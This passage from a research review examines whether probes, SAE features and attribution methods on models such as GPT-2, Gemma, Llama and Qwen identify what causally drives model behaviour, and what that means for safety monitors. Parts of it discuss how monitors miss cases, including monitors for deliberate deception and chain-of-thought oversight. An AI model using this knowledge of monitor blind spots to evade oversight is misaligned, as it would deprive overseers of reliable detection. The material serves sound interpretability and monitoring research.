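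Xie and Al-Moubayed used SHAP, integrated gradients and a gradient multiplied by the feature's distance from its average. These methods agree exactly on a linear probe, so the comparison used a small neural network probe trained on 116 of the features. The methods' rankings correlated with one another at 0.42 to 0.80, but with the size of the measured effects at only 0.20 to 0.28, and with the signed effects at −0.16 to −0.03. Of the six correlations with effects, only those of SHAP and integrated gradients with effect size were statistically significant after correction for the number of tests. Agreement between the methods is thus poor evidence that they have found what drives GPT-2, because all three explain the same probe and can agree about it while being wrong about the language model.

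The failure to predict signs probably has a simpler cause. For the linear probe, the averaged attribution of feature $j$ is

$$\Phi_j = w_j\,(\bar{x}_j - \mu_j)$$

where $\bar{x}_j$ is the feature's average activation over 2,000 test reviews and $\mu_j$ is its average over 100 reference reviews from the same collection. These averages differ only through sampling error, so the sign of $\Phi_j$ is close to a coin toss. The probe's raw weights don't have this problem, and their correlation with the signed effects was 0.41. The weights therefore contained real information about which way a feature pushes GPT-2, although they were almost useless for predicting how strongly (0.10).

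They also checked the attributions on 100 pairs of sentences with a known change in sentiment. They either added a clause that expressed a sentiment to a neutral sentence or deleted the only emotional word from an emotional one. SHAP tended to give higher scores to features whose activation had changed than to random features for additions (AUROC 0.792), but hardly at all for deletions (0.520). The deletions did affect GPT-2, whose preference moved in the expected direction in 77% of those pairs.

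Xie and Al-Moubayed suggest that a deletion changes many features, each by too little to detect. Position may also matter, because they computed attributions only at the last token, where an added clause ends, while a deleted word can come from anywhere in the sentence. Under either explanation, a missing word could have an effect even when attributions are low.

The main weakness of the study is its measure of behaviour. The study did not ask GPT-2 to judge the reviews, and the model's preference between two possible next words only loosely indicates the sentiment it represents. Some of the poor agreement may therefore come from the measure rather than the attributions.

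### What observed activations leave undetermined

People often choose SAE features for an intervention by how their activations vary with some behaviour over many prompts. Guo, Li and Chen (2026), in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, prove that such data generally can't determine what the intervention will do. Suppose a hidden state has two units, and the second is 0 on every observed prompt. The functions

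$$f = h_1 \qquad \text{and} \qquad f = h_1 + 5h_2$$

then give the same output on all of them. Every correlation, significance test and probe trained on the data is the same for both functions. But raising $h_2$ by 1 leaves the first output unchanged and raises the second by 5. In general, the data leave an edit's effect undetermined if the edit, on average, moves the state in a direction in which the observed states don't vary.

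An analyst who has the model can resolve the ambiguity by running the model on the edited state or computing a gradient. The effect is therefore knowable, and the theorem is a reason to experiment on the model.

Guo and colleagues also report that nearly all of a typical edit lay outside the directions covered by their data. This is partly because they analysed prompts in groups of at most eleven. Eleven hidden states can vary in no more than ten directions, so almost any edit would lie mostly outside them. They acknowledge that a larger sample might cover many more directions. Some directions would then have too little data, which is a less serious problem than having none.

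### Why a probe's prediction differs from a gradient's

Even with enough data, a probe can give a poor estimate of an edit's effect. Guo and colleagues fit a linear regression of the model's output on a feature's activation. Multiplying its slope by the average size of the edit gives the change the probe implies, $\rho$. They compare this with the attribution $\alpha$, which multiplies the edit by the model's gradient on each prompt and then averages the products. The difference splits exactly into three terms:

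$$\rho - \alpha = s + c - e$$

Each of these small examples isolates one term.

| Term | Function and natural inputs | Edit | Probe's prediction | Gradient's prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stein residual, $s$ | $f = x^3$, with $x$ either −1 or 1 | Add 1 to $x$ | 1 | 3 |
| Omitted variable, $c$ | $f = h_2$, with $h_2$ always equal to $h_1$ | Add 1 to $h_1$ | 1 | 0 |
| Edit-gradient covariance, $e$ | $f = x^2/4$, with $x$ either 0 or 2 | Set $x$ to 0 | −0.5 | −1 |

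The Stein residual appears when the output curves between prompts. For example, the straight line through the points of $x^3$ at $x = -1$ and $x = 1$ has a slope of 1, but the curve has a slope of 3 at both points.

The omitted-variable term appears when the probed feature varies together with something the edit doesn't change. Here the probe reads $h_1$ and the model uses its copy, $h_2$. This case is the most relevant for the reviewer, because training a monitor on correlations doesn't identify which copy the assistant uses. The two copies can also be at different token positions.

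The edit-gradient covariance appears when an edit is larger on the prompts where the model is more sensitive to it. In the example, ablation removes 0 from one input, where the gradient is 0, and 2 from the other, where the gradient is 1, so the average product of edit and gradient is −1. Multiplying the probe's slope of 0.5 by the average edit of −1 gives −0.5.

The theorem measures how far a probe is from a gradient estimate of the effect, and this last example shows that the gradient estimate can be inaccurate. Setting $x$ to 0 lowers the output by 1 when $x$ is 2 and changes nothing when $x$ is already 0, so the true average effect is −0.5. The probe's estimate matches this, but the gradient estimate is off by a factor of two.

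Guo and colleagues therefore also ran the interventions. They tested GPT-2, two Gemma models and Llama-3.1-8B on tasks such as recalling capitals and simple arithmetic, and measured the log-probability of the answer. In one example, Gemma-2-9B assigns a probability of 0.349 to "Turkish" as the completion of "In Turkey, people commonly speak". Ablating the feature that a statistical selection method ranked first barely changed this probability, while ablating the feature ranked 23rd raised it to 0.403. They chose the example after seeing the main results, so it illustrates the problem but doesn't show how common it is.

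Across all single-feature ablations that had any effect, gradients predicted the correct sign in 91% to 97% of cases, depending on the model, and probes in 17% to 35%. The low percentages for probes reflect many predictions of zero, which Guo and colleagues count as wrong, so they don't show that probes usually predict the wrong sign. The probes read only the last token and therefore predict no change for a feature that is active only at earlier tokens. In three of the four models, about 30% to 37% of the selected features had a clear effect according to the gradient but almost no effect according to the probe.

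The probes also greatly overestimated effect sizes. For the selected features, the gradient estimate of the change per unit was typically 3% to 5% of the probe's estimate. In a separate set of features, the effects of small edits to the model closely matched the gradient. Probes that averaged over all positions missed fewer features but still overestimated the effects. For edits five times as large as a feature's highest observed activation, most gradient estimates were wrong by more than half their size.

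These probes predict the model's own output from one feature, while a monitor predicts a label that people or another model assigned to a conversation. A monitor's weights are therefore even less likely to match the features' effects on the reply. The reviewer could use attribution patching to shortlist the features that affect the reply, then ablate those features to check.

### A monitor for irrelevant details in physics problems

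Mishra, Sharma and Kumar (2026), in *Confidence Without Cause*, studied a monitor and a causal mechanism for the same behaviour. They wrote 155 physics problems, each in four versions that differ only in a detail that can't affect the answer. In one problem, the model computes an object's kinetic energy from its mass and speed, and the text also mentions the laboratory's floor area. Qwen2.5-7B gave the right answer each time, but when the floor area changed from 10 to 80 square metres, the probability it assigned to that answer fell by about two thirds.

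A problem counted as sensitive if the log-probability of the right answer fell by at least 0.5 between the original version and any other. Half of the 140 problems in the main set were sensitive for Qwen. A linear probe on the hidden state at layer 18, read before the model began to answer, predicted which problems were sensitive with an AUROC of 0.760. A classifier that used only the uncertainty of the model's next-token distribution reached 0.727, and the difference was within the margin of error.

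To look for a cause, they knocked out attention heads on 20 strongly sensitive problems and measured how much of the drop in log-probability disappeared. A score of 1 means the entire drop disappeared.

| Intervention | Average recovery |
|---|---|
| Knock out four heads in layer 16 | 1.87 |
| Knock out head 11 alone | 1.85 |
| Random changes of the same size | 0.02 |
| Insert activity from a problem with a distracting detail but no sensitivity | 0.59 |

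Almost all of the effect came from head 11. Knocking it out gave a score above 1, which means that Qwen became more confident with the distracting detail than in the original version. Knocking out the four heads left accuracy on 40 other problems almost unchanged (70.0% before and 71.3% after), so it probably didn't cause general damage. The 0.59 in the last row suggests that about a third of head 11's effect isn't specific to sensitivity. The same procedure found no reliable effect in Llama or DeepSeek at the sites tested.

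This is good evidence that head 11 contributes to Qwen's sensitivity, but it doesn't explain the monitor's score. The probe reads a state two layers later, and could be reading either what head 11 wrote or some property of the problem that tends to accompany sensitivity. Two results from Mishra and colleagues suggest the second, at least in part. First, adding the probe's direction to the states of stable problems made only 37% of them sensitive, even at twice the usual size. Second, the probe's most confident errors were on problems that resembled sensitive ones but didn't contain a number close to the answer. The largest falls in confidence came when such a number was present, as when a torque of 6.9 appeared in a problem whose answer was 6.928. The probe's score thus seems to track the type of problem better than the closeness of the numbers. A more direct test of what the probe reads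 would be to knock out head 11 and record the probe's score on the same prompts.

### Whether prediction is enough

A monitor is meant to flag the right cases, so it arguably does not matter whether the model uses what the monitor reads. The probes for high-stakes conversations support this view, since they worked well on data from new sources whether or not Llama used the information they read.

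Carmichael (2026), in *Architecture Determines Observability of Transformers*, measures what a linear probe can extract from a hidden state, and states that this is different from what the model's own computation uses. His probes predict how improbable the model considered the token that actually came next. In 14 models, controlling for the model's confidence and the length of the hidden state removed 60% of the correlation on average, so probes without such a control mostly repeat what the output probabilities already show.

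The rest of the signal was still somewhat useful. Carmichael trained a probe on Wikipedia text and applied it to question answering without further training. The probe flagged 20% of cases and caught about one in eight confident errors that a confidence monitor missed. Flagging 20% at random would also catch some of these errors, up to one in five, so the figure alone doesn't show how much the probe adds.

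One argument for monitoring the features that drive the model's behaviour is that such a monitor may keep working on new data. Suppose nearly all the high-stakes conversations in the monitor's training set are about medicine. The probe may learn to read medical vocabulary, while the assistant's cautious replies depend on a separate feature for danger. When users start asking about legal emergencies, a monitor that reads medical vocabulary will miss them, but one that reads the danger feature may still work. The correlation between medical vocabulary and high stakes can disappear when the data change, whereas if the model uses the danger feature to produce cautious replies, it can't produce them by that route without the feature.

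This argument has two gaps. First, the model may have another route to the same behaviour, as when a backup head takes over. Second, a monitor that reads the features the assistant uses shares the assistant's mistakes. If the assistant doesn't detect that two medicines are dangerous together, its danger feature stays inactive, its reply is not cautious enough, and the monitor misses the case that most needed a reviewer. A probe that reads drug names might catch it.

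Whether a monitor needs to read features that drive the model's behaviour depends on what it is meant to detect. A monitor for high-stakes conversations detects a property of the conversation, so it should be judged by its accuracy on new conversations, even if the assistant never uses the features it reads. A monitor for deliberate deception has to detect something about the model, because the same sentence can be a lie or an honest mistake. Reading only a correlate of lying, such as an instruction to lie in the prompt, is therefore much riskier. An engineer who plans to change the assistant's behaviour by editing the features a monitor reads needs causal evidence in either case.

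In *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability*, Li, Ma and colleagues (2026) give examples in which causal evidence and successful monitoring occur separately, using monitors that read a model's written reasoning instead of its hidden states. In one study, they had DeepSeek-14B look for security flaws in code and found a probe direction associated with identifying a flaw. Ablating it changed the model's verdict in 15 of 59 cases, compared with 5 to 11 for random directions, a difference at the edge of statistical significance. A panel of three language models, which saw the code, the reasoning and the correct answer, graded 42% of the analyses correctly, less than the 53% it would have scored by giving every analysis the most common grade.

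In Li and colleagues' other study, the model answered factual questions that sometimes included a hint from a supposed authority. A monitor correctly identified which answers the hint had changed, but seven analyses of the model's internals did not isolate a compact mechanism. Li and colleagues note that a rule based on the final answer alone did equally well, so the monitoring task was easy. The security study is only indirect evidence about probes, because the panel never had access to the direction that influenced the verdict. The panel's failure doesn't show that a monitor reading that direction would fail.

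### Whether used features generalise better

An engineer could test the claim about new data directly by training two monitors that are equally accurate on familiar data, then comparing them on a different kind of conversation. One monitor would read only features whose ablation changes the model's behaviour, and the other only features whose ablation doesn't. None of the experiments described here made this comparison. Tiwari and colleagues held out half of their statements, but these covered the same twelve categories as the other half.

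The physics study has the closest evidence. Mishra and colleagues chose the heads in layer 16 using problems where the distracting quantity had the same units as the answer. Knocking out these heads also worked when the distracting quantity was unrelated, such as a temperature in a problem about force, even though the probe directions for the two kinds of problem were almost perpendicular (cosine similarity 0.018). It mostly failed when the versions of a problem stated the same quantity in different units, with a recovery below 0.35 on four of five such problems.

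Mishra and colleagues conclude that the two kinds of problem share a mechanism but need different readouts. This would favour monitors that read the mechanism, but the near-zero similarity between the two probes is weak evidence for different readouts. The study had only 35 problems with an unrelated quantity, and a hidden state in Qwen has 3,584 dimensions. With so few examples, noise could make two probes nearly perpendicular even if they were trained on the same kind of problem. Testing a probe on the kind of problem it wasn't trained on would show more clearly whether it transfers.

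A frozen probe reached an AUROC of 0.820 across 15 problems written after its training, but only 0.667 and 0.688 within the two kinds of problem in the set. Much of the higher figure came from telling the two kinds apart, since one kind was sensitive more often. With so few problems, these figures are too imprecise to show how well the probe generalises. There is also no monitor built on head 11 to compare it with.
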